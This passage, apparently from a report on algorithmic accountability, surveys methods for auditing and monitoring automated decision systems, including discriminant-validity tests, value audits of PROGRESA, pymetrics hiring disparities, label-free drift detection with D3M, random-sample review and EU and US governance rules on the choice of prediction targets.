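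The choice of target also mattered more than the choice among models that predict one target almost equally well. Switching between such models could change the decision for about 1 to 2 per cent of patients, while changing the weights on the targets could change it for nearly 5 per cent. The size of this gap is uncertain, because the formula cited for one figure divides by the number of selected patients and the formula for the other divides by the number of all patients. When the programme selected the top 10 per cent, more than half of those selected were the same whatever the weights.

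Such agreement is reassuring only if the candidate targets do not share an error. All three come from records of medical care, so someone who rarely sees a doctor could rank low on each of them and look like patient S. The comparison also shows the consequences of each target but not which target is right. An organisation could use the comparison to find the weights that make its results look best.

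### Testing for something the score should not predict

A questionnaire meant to measure depression might instead measure anxiety, which often accompanies it. Psychologists say a measure has discriminant validity if it does not capture things it is not meant to measure. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) turned this idea into a statistical test for software that predicts yes-or-no outcomes.

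The auditor first lists one or more permissible proxies, Y₁ to Y_M, which are outcomes that the score may reasonably predict. The auditor also names an impermissible proxy, Ỹ, such as race or gender. If L is the loss from using the score to predict an outcome and E is the average over the population, the score passes when

E[L(Ỹ)] > E[L(Yⱼ)] for every permissible proxy Yⱼ

In words, the score must predict every permissible outcome better than the impermissible one. A score may still correlate with race, since past inequality can link race to real success. With several permissible proxies, the test works as follows:

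1. On one part of the data, the auditor fits a curve for each outcome that converts the score into a probability of that outcome.
2. On the rest of the data, the auditor calculates each person's loss for every outcome and ranks these losses from smallest to largest.
3. The auditor averages the impermissible proxy's rank over all the people.
4. A computer repeatedly shuffles each person's losses among the outcomes and recalculates the average.
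5. If the shuffled average is as high as the real one no more than 5 per cent of the time, the auditor concludes that the score has discriminant validity.

The test limits the chance of passing a bad score but not the chance of failing a good one, so a failure can mean either that the score tracks race or that there were too few cases to tell. Coston recommends collecting more data first and, if the score still fails, reconsidering what it should predict. Developers whose models fail a fairness audit often keep the target and adjust the model instead.

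Coston applied the test to a model that uses admission test scores and college grades to predict whether law students' first-year grades will be above the median. The permissible proxies were first-year grades, overall law school grades and passing the bar exam. Compared with these three outcomes, gender was the worst predicted for 45.7 per cent of people, and the model passed. Race, recorded only as white or non-white, was predicted better than all three for 91 per cent of people, and the model failed. A version trained to conceal race also failed.

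The failure on race is weaker evidence than it appears, because 93 per cent of the people in the data were white and no realistic model could have passed the test for race on these data. A useless score that gave everyone a 93 per cent chance of being white would have an average log loss of about 0.25, while one that gave everyone an even chance of above-median grades would have a loss of 0.69. Coston converts the score separately for each outcome to prevent such differences in base rates from affecting the result, but this arithmetic suggests that they still do.

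There is still reason to worry about the model, because its score separated white from non-white applicants much better than it separated successful students from the rest. Its AUC, which does not depend on how common each outcome is, was 0.89 for race, 0.76 for passing the bar and 0.63 for first-year grades.

Coston also tested COMPAS, a risk score used in American criminal courts, on records from Broward County, Florida. The permissible proxy was a new arrest within two years. The test did not show that COMPAS predicted this better than it predicted whether a defendant was under 25. Fewer than a third of the defendants were that young, so unequal base rates may have affected this result too. COMPAS also narrowly failed the comparison with race, where the p-value was 0.0255 and the limit, adjusted for testing two hypotheses, was 0.025.

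With a slightly larger sample, COMPAS might have passed the test for race, but that would not have made it a valid measure of reoffending. The test can rule out a particular wrong target, but it cannot show that the permissible proxy is a good one. Arrests are a biased record of crime, and the data leave out defendants who stayed in jail, which is another case of selective labels.

### Recovering values from past decisions

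An anti-poverty programme may put one family ahead of another because that family will benefit more or because the programme gives its welfare more weight. Suppose a grant would bring family A 30 units of benefit and family B 10, and the programme chooses A. It would make that choice even if it valued a unit of benefit to A at only 40 per cent of a unit to B, so the choice does not show that it gives A's welfare more weight.

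Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *What Do Policies Value?*, developed a method for separating the two explanations, which they call a kind of "value audit". They write the value of helping household i as

wᵢ × (b₁Δ₁ᵢ + b₂Δ₂ᵢ + … + a)

Each Δ is the programme's effect on one outcome for that household, such as its consumption or a child's health, and each b is the weight on that outcome. The term a is the value of giving the household the benefit regardless of its measured effects, and w is the weight on the household's welfare. The auditor first estimates the effects, ideally from a randomised trial, then finds the values of w, b and a that make the programme's actual ranking most likely.

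Björkegren and colleagues applied this method to PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that began paying cash to poor families in 1997. The programme ranked households by a poverty score and started in 320 villages chosen at random from 506, which makes its effects easier to estimate. Indigenous households ranked much higher than otherwise similar ones, but they also gained more from the money. Once the researchers accounted for this larger gain, the implied weight on Indigenous households' welfare was about a sixth lower than for other households.

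In 2003, a new poverty score raised the weight on indigenous households to slightly above the weight on other households. That was close to what 429 Mexican residents preferred in a 2023 survey. The residents also put more weight on children's health than was implicit in the original programme.

Officials can run the same calculations before they adopt a policy. The researchers calculated that if school attendance had been PROGRESA's only goal, the programme should have favoured richer and smaller households. If consumption had been its only goal, it should have given indigenous households even higher priority than it did.

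These results themselves depend on value judgements. The main estimate treats equal percentage increases in consumption as equally valuable, so an extra peso counts for more when it goes to a poor family. If every peso counts the same, the implied weight on indigenous households becomes positive, but remains much smaller than their high ranking would suggest. An auditor who reported only one version could tell officials that they had undervalued indigenous families or favoured them, depending on which assumption the auditor chose.

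The full method also requires characteristics that affect how much a household benefits but that the programme does not value in themselves. For PROGRESA, the researchers used details of household composition, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34. If officials had treated such a detail as a sign of hardship, the method's results could wrongly suggest that they were interested in some outcome when they were concerned about hardship. The recovered weights also do not show what anyone intended. PROGRESA's designers ranked households before the trial had measured who would benefit, and they may have expected different effects.

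An auditor can easily obtain an automated system's ranking by running the software on as many cases as needed. The effects of the decisions are harder to estimate, because few organisations have run a trial that shows how much different people gain from a place on a programme or lose when a payment stops.

### Auditing a system before its release

An auditor who arrives after release may find that nobody remembers why the team chose its target. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) proposed a five-stage process in which employees outside the product team audit a system while their colleagues are still building it.

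| Stage | What the auditors do | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Examine the intended use and whom it could harm | Ethics review, social impact assessment |
| Mapping | Interview the team and work out who has a stake in the system | Stakeholder map, interview records, list of possible failures |
| Artefact collection | Check that the team has documented its work | Checklist, descriptions of the model and data |
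| Testing | Try to make the system fail and rate the risks | Test results, risk chart |
| Reflection | Compare the findings with the company's principles and agree on changes | Plan for fixes, design history, summary report |

The company then decides whether to release the system. The list of possible failures follows a method from safety engineering, in which people ask how each part could fail, how likely that is and how bad the result would be.

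The first two stages and the design history are the most useful for questioning a metric. At CarCorp, the car-loan company described earlier, a design history would have recorded that the definition of a "good lead" changed from someone a dealer could finance to someone with a credit score over 500. An auditor could then have asked what happened to people below that line. But the process does not guarantee that anyone will ask, and a team can complete every document even if the target is badly chosen.

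Companies seldom publish their internal audits, so there is little public evidence of how often they have led a company to change a target or stop a release. In a rare published example of a related kind of audit, Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022) examined software that finds hip fractures on X-rays and had outperformed five radiologists in a test. They found that it made more errors on patients with abnormal bones, and that its threshold behaved differently on images from another hospital. An average would have hidden these problems. But whether a bone is broken is an unusually clear target, so the case is little evidence of how well such audits detect a badly chosen target.

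Internal auditors can see code and plans that outsiders cannot, but they work for the company whose product they are judging. Managers can narrow the scope of an audit, overrule its findings or keep them private.

### Hiring software that looked fair on average

Even an audit that accepts the target can miss a problem if it combines the wrong cases. American regulators usually check for possible discrimination in hiring with the four-fifths rule, which compares each group's selection rate with the highest group's rate. A ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign if the difference is also statistically significant. The following invented figures show how combining jobs can hide a problem.

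| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Lower rate divided by higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.71 |
| Finance | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Both | 110 of 200 | 110 of 200 | 1.00 |

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, found that this happens in practice. They obtained records from pymetrics, whose software screens job applicants by how they play online games. The data cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The software recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of White applicants. The ratio of these rates is 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule and agrees with the company's own earlier analysis.

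When the researchers analysed each position separately and corrected for multiple comparisons, 10.6 per cent of positions failed the test for Black applicants and 5.3 per cent for Asian applicants. If both groups had been recommended for those positions at the rate of the most selected group, about 40,800 more applications would have gone forward.

Nearly 31 per cent of Black applicants applied to at least one position that failed the test for their group, and such positions received 25.9 per cent of applications from Black people. In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, Dunham (2026) rounds the second figure to 26 per cent and gives it as the share of Black applicants rather than applications.

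The company aimed to remove bias from every model, and outside researchers it funded had confirmed that the training of seven models included a constraint against adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues still found disparities among the people who actually applied. They probably missed some, because they could not test positions with fewer than 30 applicants who had given their race, and only about 40 per cent of applicants had done so.

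An audit of a single employer would also miss the harm to applicants whom the software repeatedly fails to recommend. Of the people who applied to ten positions, it recommended 4 per cent for none of them, which is more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. The company reused each person's game results for 330 days, and some employers shared the same model, so a poor result could count against someone at several employers. By contrast, an earlier experiment sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large companies and found that rejection by every company was about as common as independent decisions would produce.

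Analysing each position separately is better than combining them, but it does not examine what the model is trained to predict. To build a model, pymetrics took at least 50 people who already held the job and trained the software to distinguish their gameplay from that of random people in its database. A high score therefore means that someone plays like the current staff. Bommasani and colleagues had no data on how well anyone did the job, so they could not check whether this similarity is a good proxy for performance. They also do not know whom the employers hired. A failed four-fifths test does not by itself make a practice illegal.

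The study covers only one company, partly because few companies share such data. Under the agreement, pymetrics could not edit or veto the research. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their results will make other companies less willing to offer the same access.

### Whether auditors may question the objective

*AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) argues that audits should cover the objective as well as the model. Otherwise a political choice about what to predict can become a technical target, pass compliance tests and be presented to the public with an auditor's approval. The paper calls this risk "bias laundering", though it does not mean that auditors hide anything on purpose.

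One proposal is for every audit of an important system to establish who defined the problem, who controls the system, who gains from it, who is harmed by its errors, and who can contest its decisions. To answer the first question, the auditor would name whoever chose the objective, list the alternatives they considered and explain why each proxy represents the social goal. The audit would also describe what would happen without automation. Both savings and burdens would count towards the system's performance, so an agency could not report lower staff costs while ignoring the hours that claimants spend on appeals.

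Their article is an opinion piece, and they do not report a trial of the idea. Their main example is the health-cost algorithm, which would have passed an audit of its accuracy.

Many people would object that auditors have no authority to judge policy. Nobody elected them, and they may understand statistics but have no special insight into whether a city should help its poorest residents or those who would gain most. If auditors can fail a system for having the wrong goal, a private auditing firm could in effect overrule a legislature.

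Auditors should not choose a system's goal, but they can investigate it. An auditor of the UK liver transplant scheme could calculate who would move up or down the list if the score counted ten years of survival instead of five, and leave the decision to the health service. Some cases do not need a policy decision. Without taking a view on how generous unemployment benefits should be, an auditor could have reported that Michigan's software treated an unanswered form as proof of intent to defraud.

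Testing a metric is harder to separate from making value judgements when an organisation has never stated its purpose clearly. If a hospital says only that its programme is for "high-risk" patients, an auditor has to interpret the phrase before testing anything. All three statistical methods also require some value judgements, such as which targets are defensible, which proxies are impermissible or whether an extra peso matters more to a poor family. Auditors cannot avoid these choices, but they can publish them and show how the results change under different ones.

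An auditor may also need more than interviews to find out who chose the objective. Few participants in the Claude Code experiment mentioned the AI agent when they explained their decisions, so an auditor would have learned more from their saved conversations with it.

Ragnedda and Ruiu also want affected communities to have a say in a system's objectives before anyone uses it. An auditor can check whether that happened but has no power to arrange it. Ragnedda and Ruiu note that some frameworks require documentation without making clear who has the authority to challenge a system's purpose. Where nobody has that authority, an organisation can keep using a target even after an auditor shows that it is wrong.

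## Monitoring systems that run without users

An audit examines a system at one point in time, but the data, the software and the people it affects keep changing afterwards. Monitoring continues as long as the system runs. To detect a mistake in a metric, a monitor needs information that the metric does not contain. For example, Michigan's count of fraud findings could not show that most of the findings were wrong, but phone calls to claimants' employers might have revealed the errors.

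### What ordinary monitoring misses

Engineers usually check whether software is running (uptime), how quickly it responds (latency) and how often it reports errors. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 sources in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*. They note that a machine-learning system can pass all these checks while its predictions get worse, because it still returns valid-looking answers on time.

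*Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) describes a system that approved requests using data from a profile service. When that service slowed down, the system filled the gaps with old or default values and wrongly approved some requests. The logs showed no failure because the values had the right format. Another system had to answer within 100 to 150 milliseconds. Under heavy load, it skipped part of the data and used a simpler model, which kept its response times low but made its decisions worse. Pandey describes these cases briefly and does not name the organisations, so they show how such faults arise but not how common they are.

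Many teams also watch for drift, a change in the statistics of the inputs or predictions. If the average age of applicants jumps from 40 to 400, for example, something has broken. But a drift monitor compares new data with a baseline, so it can miss a rule that was wrong from the start. Michigan's software averaged quarterly wages the same way throughout, so any baseline taken after its launch would have included the fault.

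The link between inputs and outcomes can also change while the inputs look the same, which engineers call concept drift. After a factory closes, for example, applicants with the same recorded income and credit history may default more often. Only two of the 94 sources monitored concept drift.

For *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) held seven focus groups on what teams actually record, with 37 practitioners from six organisations in banking, technology and online retail.

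| What teams record | Focus groups, out of seven |
|---|---|
| Statistics on the model's predictions | 6 |
| Statistics on the inputs the model receives | 5 |
| Actions taken on the predictions | 4 |
| Outcomes, such as sales or prevented losses | 4 |
| The model's speed and workload | 3 |

One team discovered only after a few months that a filter had been excluding a quarter of its data. The counts are a rough guide to practice because the sample is small and Leest and colleagues did not inspect the teams' dashboards. Still, the counts suggest that teams monitor a model's predictions more often than what happens afterwards.

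### Monitoring without outcomes

Some monitors need only the system's inputs and predictions. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, propose one called D3M, short for Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring. Many slightly different models can fit the same training data about equally well. They tend to agree on familiar cases and disagree on unfamiliar ones, so a rise in disagreement may mean that the model has started to fail. D3M has three steps:

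1. **Train.** Engineers train a neural network whose last layer gives a range of plausible scores for each case. The average of the range determines the official prediction, and random draws from it supply alternative predictions.
2. **Calibrate.** The engineers take a batch of cases that they had set aside from the original data. They draw many sets of alternative predictions, calculate how often each set differs from the official one, and keep the highest rate. They repeat this for many batches.
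3. **Deploy.** They calculate the same figure for a batch of new cases and compare it with the calibration figures.

In symbols, for a batch of m cases:

φ = the highest value, over all sets of alternative predictions, of (number of disagreements) / m

D3M raises an alarm if φ for the new batch is at or above the 1 − α quantile of the calibration values, where α is the false-alarm rate the organisation will accept. Suppose α is 0.1, each batch has 50 cases, and nine in ten calibration batches had at most 8 disagreements. A new batch with 11 would trigger an alarm.

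Nguyen and colleagues prove guarantees for an idealised version of D3M that makes yes-or-no predictions. If the data change without reducing the model's accuracy, the false-alarm rate is at most α plus a term that shrinks exponentially as the training set grows. If the change reduces accuracy and raises the maximum disagreement, D3M will probably detect it, given enough cases. But some harmful changes do not raise the maximum disagreement, and D3M detects these only about as often as it raises false alarms, however many cases it processes.

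D3M was tested with α set to 0.1 on three public datasets where the model was known to do worse on the new data. The table shows how often D3M raised an alarm.

| Data | 10 new cases | 20 new cases | 50 new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease records from different hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% |
| A newly collected set of small photographs | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| Lymph node images from different hospitals | 89% | 93% | 99% |

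The heart disease results varied widely, with standard deviations of 19 to 33 percentage points across ten runs, which probably explains why detection fell when the batch grew from 10 to 20. An earlier method, Detectron, detected more in six of the nine comparisons, but it needs the original training data and further training each time it runs.

Nguyen and colleagues also used hospital records to predict which patients would die within 14 days. A model trained on data from before 2018 stayed about as accurate in later years, and D3M rarely raised an alarm. When they trained a model only on adults aged 18 to 52 and applied it to other ages as well, accuracy fell and D3M detected the change.

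D3M's guarantees assume that the correct answer for a given case has not changed since training, so they do not cover concept drift. D3M also cannot detect a poor prediction target. If a hospital trains a model to predict medical costs, the alternative models will predict costs too, and all of them can misjudge patients' needs in the same way.

### Complaints, reversals and guardrail metrics

Organisations often already have some evidence from outside the model. One practitioner told Leest and colleagues, "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool," meaning that co-workers report any output that looks odd. A system without users has no colleagues to do this, but the people it affects may still complain or appeal.

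Suppose software stops 1,000 payments, 70 people appeal and 50 of them win. If the appeal decisions are correct, the software was wrong to stop at least 5 per cent of the payments. Nobody has checked the 930 decisions that weren't appealed, so the true error rate could be anywhere from 5 to 98 per cent. A small number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that a system works. If a high proportion of appeals succeed, that is a good reason to examine the other cases. The organisation should also count returned letters and abandoned phone calls, which suggest that some people had no chance to complain.

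A guardrail metric is a second metric that must not get worse while the system optimises the main one. Pandey describes a ranking system that was meant to show people useful content but was optimised for clicks. Clicks rose and the AUC stayed stable, but the system increasingly showed sensational and repetitive items, and fewer users came back. The problem took several weeks to detect, partly because other teams owned the long-term figures. A guardrail on returning users could have shortened this delay but not removed it, because return rates take time to measure.

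A useful guardrail metric must be able to get worse when the main metric improves for the wrong reasons. In Michigan, the share of fraud findings that an independent examiner would reverse could have served as a guardrail, but penalty income could not. Somebody also has to decide how far the guardrail may worsen before the organisation acts, which is another value assumption. If managers later reward staff for improving the guardrail, it becomes a target as well.

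Watching more numbers produces more false alarms. One of the focus groups responded only when several signals changed together, such as missing inputs and an unusual pattern of predictions. Suppose each of two independent signals gives a false alarm in 5 per cent of weeks and detects 80 per cent of faults. Requiring both signals before responding cuts false alarms to 0.25 per cent of weeks, but cuts detection to 64 per cent. That trade-off may suit a film recommender better than software that stops people's income.

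### Reviewing a random sample

An organisation can also ask an expert to re-examine decisions chosen at random. If a share e of all decisions is wrong, the chance that a sample of n contains at least one error is

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

If 5 per cent of a system's decisions are wrong, a random sample of 59 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If only 1 per cent are wrong, the same chance requires a sample of 299. These sample sizes hardly depend on how many decisions the system makes, provided that it makes far more than the sample contains. At 20 minutes each, 59 reviews would take about 20 hours, which most organisations could manage every month.

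Including an error is not the same as finding it. If the reviewer recognises only half of the errors, the required samples roughly double:

| Share of decisions that are wrong | Cases needed if the reviewer recognises every error | Cases needed if the reviewer recognises half |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |

Even a large sample will not reveal a faulty rule if reviewers apply the same rule as the software, as Michigan's examiners did. Reviewers need other evidence, such as a call to the claimant, and should reach their own answer before they see the software's, to reduce automation bias. Planting known errors in the sample gives a rough estimate of how many errors reviewers recognise.

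The sample should include both flagged and unflagged cases, as Naveed and colleagues recommend. A review of flagged cases alone would never find a fraud that the software missed or a child whose case it wrongly screened out.

Sampling from all decisions can also be an inefficient way to find errors that affect a small group. Suppose the software is wrong about half the people in a group that accounts for 2 per cent of cases, and right about everyone else. A reviewer would need 299 cases drawn from the whole population for a 95 per cent chance of including an error, but only 5 drawn from that group. However, someone has to suspect the group before a reviewer can sample it separately.

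A small sample is more useful for detecting a problem than for estimating how common it is. Three errors in 59 cases suggest an error rate of 5 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 1 to 14 per cent.

### Random exceptions

Even an excellent reviewer cannot tell whether a rejected loan applicant would have repaid, because a refused loan has no repayment record. In some other fields, an organisation can follow up the cases it rejected. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) does this for software that trades crypto tokens. This works because a token's price keeps moving whether or not the software buys it.

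When loan officers overrule a score to approve an applicant, the lender gets some evidence of whether people the software would refuse repay their loans. Lenders that approve and price loans without human intervention, such as the personal loan platform in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), have to collect this evidence deliberately. They can do this by approving a few randomly chosen applicants whom the software would normally refuse.

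The lender described earlier refused 1,000 people a year because it put their risk of default at 20 per cent, when it was really 6. Suppose a repaid loan earns $70 and a default loses $630, so that lending breaks even at a risk of 10 per cent. The lender could test its estimate by approving 100 of these people at random. If the estimate were right, the loans would on average produce 20 defaults and a loss of $7,000. At the true risk, they would on average produce 6 defaults and a profit of $2,800, and the lender would learn that lending to all 1,000 could earn $28,000 a year. When it retrains its model, it should count each of these loans ten times, because it approved only one in ten of this group.

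A South African lender ran an experiment of this kind in the mid-2000s, and *Expanding Credit Access* (Karlan and Zinman, 2007) used it to study the effects of borrowing. The lender charged about 200 per cent annual interest and rejected half of its new applicants. Loan officers sorted the rejected applicants into clearly unsuitable and marginal groups, and a computer then randomly selected some of the marginal group for the officers to approve. The experiment covered 787 people, according to Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation. The officers approved only 53 per cent of the selected applicants, partly because their pay encouraged caution.

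Six to twelve months later, applicants whom the computer had selected for approval were more likely to have kept their jobs, had higher incomes and were less likely to have gone hungry than those it had not selected. They also reported more stress and depression, although the research centre J-PAL later reported that symptoms of depression fell among men. The extra loans appear to have been profitable, but much less so than the lender's usual ones. Senior managers had suspected that their branches were too strict, and the results supported that suspicion. The lender merged with a bank before it could change its policy, so the experiment does not show whether a company would correct its threshold in response to such evidence.

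Random approvals can also help a lender test its software, because they represent all applicants. Using a set of such loans, *Fighting Sampling Bias* found that correcting how the lender evaluated its models was more promising than trying to repair their training data. Using the corrected evaluation to decide how many applicants to accept improved profit by about 8 per cent. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) examines software that chooses some job applicants partly to learn about them, but the study relies on past records, so it has no interview results for people the firm never interviewed.

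Whether a random exception is ethical depends largely on who could be harmed. A benefits office could let a random share of suspicious payments continue while an investigator checks them. The office might lose some money, but no claimant would lose income because of the experiment. A court could hardly release a random sample of defendants it considered dangerous, because other people might get hurt, and jailing people at random would be indefensible. Lending falls in between. The applicant wants the loan, but at 200 per cent interest a person who cannot repay may end up worse off than if the lender had refused.

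The South African lender limited the risk by excluding clearly unsuitable applicants, which meant it learned nothing about them. It did not tell applicants that its decisions were partly random. Telling them could have changed how they behaved, but an organisation could at least publish that it makes random exceptions and what limits it has set.

In two of the focus groups, teams already withheld the system's action from a small share of cases to see what would happen without it. Participants in two other groups said regulation or business risk prevented them from doing this.

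### What should follow an alarm

An alarm can be false, so the response should depend on the harm that further decisions could do. A monitor that checks once a week with a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent will raise about five false alarms a year. For a film recommender, the organisation could review a larger random sample before changing anything. If the software is taking money from people's wages, the organisation should stop it before investigating.

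Pausing an automated system works well when its decisions can wait. If a benefits office suspends automatic fraud findings, it can pursue real cases later. But stopping a system that grants benefits would leave people without money, and a donated liver will not stay usable while engineers look for a fault. In such cases, the organisation needs a simpler backup rule, tested in advance, such as offering the liver to the sickest suitable patient. It should monitor that rule too, since in one of Pandey's examples the backup model caused the poor decisions.

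Handing cases to staff requires enough people who have the information and authority to disagree with the software. An office that automated 10,000 decisions a day cannot give them all to six caseworkers. It could give the caseworkers the decisions that would do the most harm if wrong and apply a cautious rule to the rest, such as continuing to pay benefits.

Naveed and colleagues found that automated responses mainly consisted of blocking unacceptable outputs and retraining the model. Retraining cannot fix a bad target and can make matters worse. One focus group described a model that had adapted to a temporary event and then performed badly when the event ended. Naveed and colleagues suggest matching the response to the cause of the problem, for example by disconnecting a faulty data source or restoring an earlier version of the model.

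Stopping the system also does not help people it has already harmed. Michigan took two years after turning off automatic fraud findings to finish reviewing its old cases. An organisation should record which version of the software, data and threshold produced each decision, so that it can find and reopen the affected cases. It should also decide before launch who may order a pause. The law sometimes affects this choice, as the next section explains.

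### How well people have tested monitoring

Of the 94 sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed, 78 present a monitoring approach or tool. The reviewers found no formal evaluation in 45 of those 78, tests on stored data or in controlled user studies in 24, and evaluations in live production in only nine. The review excluded methods that practitioners had neither developed nor used, so purely academic proposals do not explain the shortage of live tests.

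Many of the sources without an evaluation are websites that sell or describe tools. One vendor reports that its product has monitored more than 10 billion predictions, which is evidence that people use it but not that it finds faults. The evidence is especially thin for generative AI, where 46 of the 50 sources came from outside academic publishing.

These figures show that a buyer has little public evidence for choosing among the 45 tools, not that the tools fail. Two researchers split the sources between them when recording these details, so most classifications rest on one person's reading, but modest errors would not change the overall conclusion.

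The available tests also show more about whether monitors detect technical faults than whether they help anyone. They commonly measure accuracy, processing time and changes in data, but seldom measure effects on staff or on the organisation's results. To evaluate a monitor for a benefits system, researchers would also need to measure how long wrongful decisions continued after an alarm and how many families got their money back.

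## Governing the choice of metric: who decides, who checks and what the law requires

An auditor can show that a metric is wrong, but someone with authority over the system has to change it. Governments and researchers have tried several ways to make that happen, only some of which address the choice of metric.

| What the measure demands | Example | Status in December 2026 | Does it reach the choice of metric? |
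|---|---|---|---|
| A record of what the system optimises | EU AI Act | High-risk rules start in December 2027 | Yes, if an official reads the record and acts on it |
| Criticism by independent experts | US bank guidance | Revised in April 2026, not enforceable | Yes, mainly where the bank could lose money |
| Automatic limits | EU rules on algorithmic trading | In force | No |
| A person who verifies each accusation | Michigan's unemployment law | In force since 2017 | Rarely |
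| A published audit of outcomes | New York City's hiring law | Enforced since July 2023 | No |
| Public consultation on the weights | US lung allocation | In use since March 2023 | Yes |
| A justification before use | Proposal by researchers at Princeton and Microsoft | Not law | Yes |

### A written record of what the system optimises

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, applies many of its duties only to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses borrowers. The company that supplies such a system, called the provider, must write technical documentation, and the European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the required contents. The provider must describe its main design choices, the reasons and assumptions behind them, and "what the system is designed to optimise for". It must also explain why its performance metrics suit the system and describe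 foreseeable unintended outcomes, including discrimination.

An official who read such a record could have questioned CarCorp's credit-score target, much as an internal auditor could with a design history. But Annex IV does not expressly require the provider to list the targets it rejected or name the person who made the choice. The documentation is for regulators and the bodies that certify products, so this rule gives a refused borrower no right to read it. A provider can also meet the requirement to state what the system optimises by truthfully describing a poor target, such as "the system predicts next year's medical costs". The regulator's staff would have to know why that target is a problem.

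These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, days before the high-risk rules were due to start. It postponed the rules because technical standards were late and countries had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. The rules now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the AI Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified form, so how much they reveal about their metrics will depend partly on what the Commission asks for in it.

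The Act will cover systems already in use only if their design changes significantly after the starting date, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A bank that starts using a credit model in November 2027 could therefore keep it for years without documenting its target. Replacing a bad target with a better one might count as a significant change and bring the full set of duties, so the exemption could discourage the kind of correction that documentation is supposed to prompt.

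According to the European Commission's *Article 72* page, the Act also requires providers to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime. This monitoring is meant to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, but a provider could measure accuracy against the wrong target every month without noticing the problem. Article 72 has not been postponed, but the requirements that providers must check against are not yet in force, so it will probably have little effect before December 2027. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a monitoring plan template, which the Omnibus made voluntary.

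Organisations that use a high-risk system, called deployers, have duties of their own. The European Commission's *Article 26* page requires them to:

- assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it
- tell people when they use the system to make or support decisions about them
- suspend the system, and inform the provider and the authorities, if they have reason to think it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights
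- keep the system's logs for a period that suits its purpose, and for at least six months

The duty to tell people could matter most for systems without users, because it makes complaints possible. The minimum period for keeping logs looks short, because Michigan's agency was still reviewing fraud findings almost four years after the software made the first of them.

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a voluntary record that goes further than Annex IV. Developers keep updating a Reward Report as the system, or their understanding of it, changes. An earlier paper, *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), had presented it as something to write before release. A Reward Report has six sections, and *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) describes two of them. One covers the performance metrics and the ways the system might fail.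 The other covers the outside groups the system will deal with and how it will remain accountable to them.

Gilbert and colleagues compare their form with model cards, the short standard descriptions that many developers publish with a trained model. A model card does not record why the developers chose a method, what they expected from it or what evidence would change their minds. Recording what would change their minds could be valuable for a system that nobody watches. In 2013, for example, Michigan's agency might have written that it assumed people who ignored its questionnaire meant to mislead it, and that it would doubt this if many letters came back undelivered.

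Gilbert and colleagues wrote sample reports for Meta's BlenderBot 3 chatbot, a film recommender, a game-playing program and a traffic-control project. The samples show what a finished report looks like, but they are not evidence that writing one has led a company to change its metric.

### Independent challenge in American banks

Banks have long used models to decide whom to lend to and how much money to hold in reserve. In 2011 American regulators published guidance on the risks of these models, and many people outside banking still cite that guidance as an example for AI. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, withdrew it on 17 April 2026. On the same day, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced its own version.

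The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps the most useful idea, "effective challenge", which means that objective experts examine a model critically and get it changed if necessary. They need the expertise to understand the model, the independence to be honest about it, and enough standing in the bank that people act on what they find.

Their review covers conceptual soundness, meaning the model's design, assumptions, judgements and choice of data, so reviewers can question the metric itself. They could ask why a bank predicts default within a year instead of hardship over the life of the loan, or why it trains the model only on applicants it accepted. The review also includes outcomes analysis, which compares the model's predictions with what happened. As earlier sections explained, that comparison cannot reveal mistakes about people the bank refused,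 so reviewers have to catch those mistakes when they assess conceptual soundness.

The guidance now has little force, however. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for ignoring it, though they may still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The regulators expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the regulators consider too new and fast-changing. They said in April that they would soon ask for information about how banks use these systems.

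It also defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. If a bank wrongly refuses 940 people who would have repaid, a reviewer who follows this definition will count the lost profit but has no particular reason to count the harm to the applicants. Laws against discrimination in lending protect some of them separately. An organisation that borrowed effective challenge for welfare or healthcare would first need to widen the definition of harm.

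Simple rule-based software also falls outside the guidance unless a statistical, economic or financial theory underlies it, so Michigan's logic trees would probably not have qualified as a "model". They might also escape the EU's AI Act, whose preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. Both exclusions make sense if the worry is models too complicated to understand, but less so if it is bad metrics, because Michigan's rules were easy to understand and did a great deal of harm.

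### Automatic limits in financial trading

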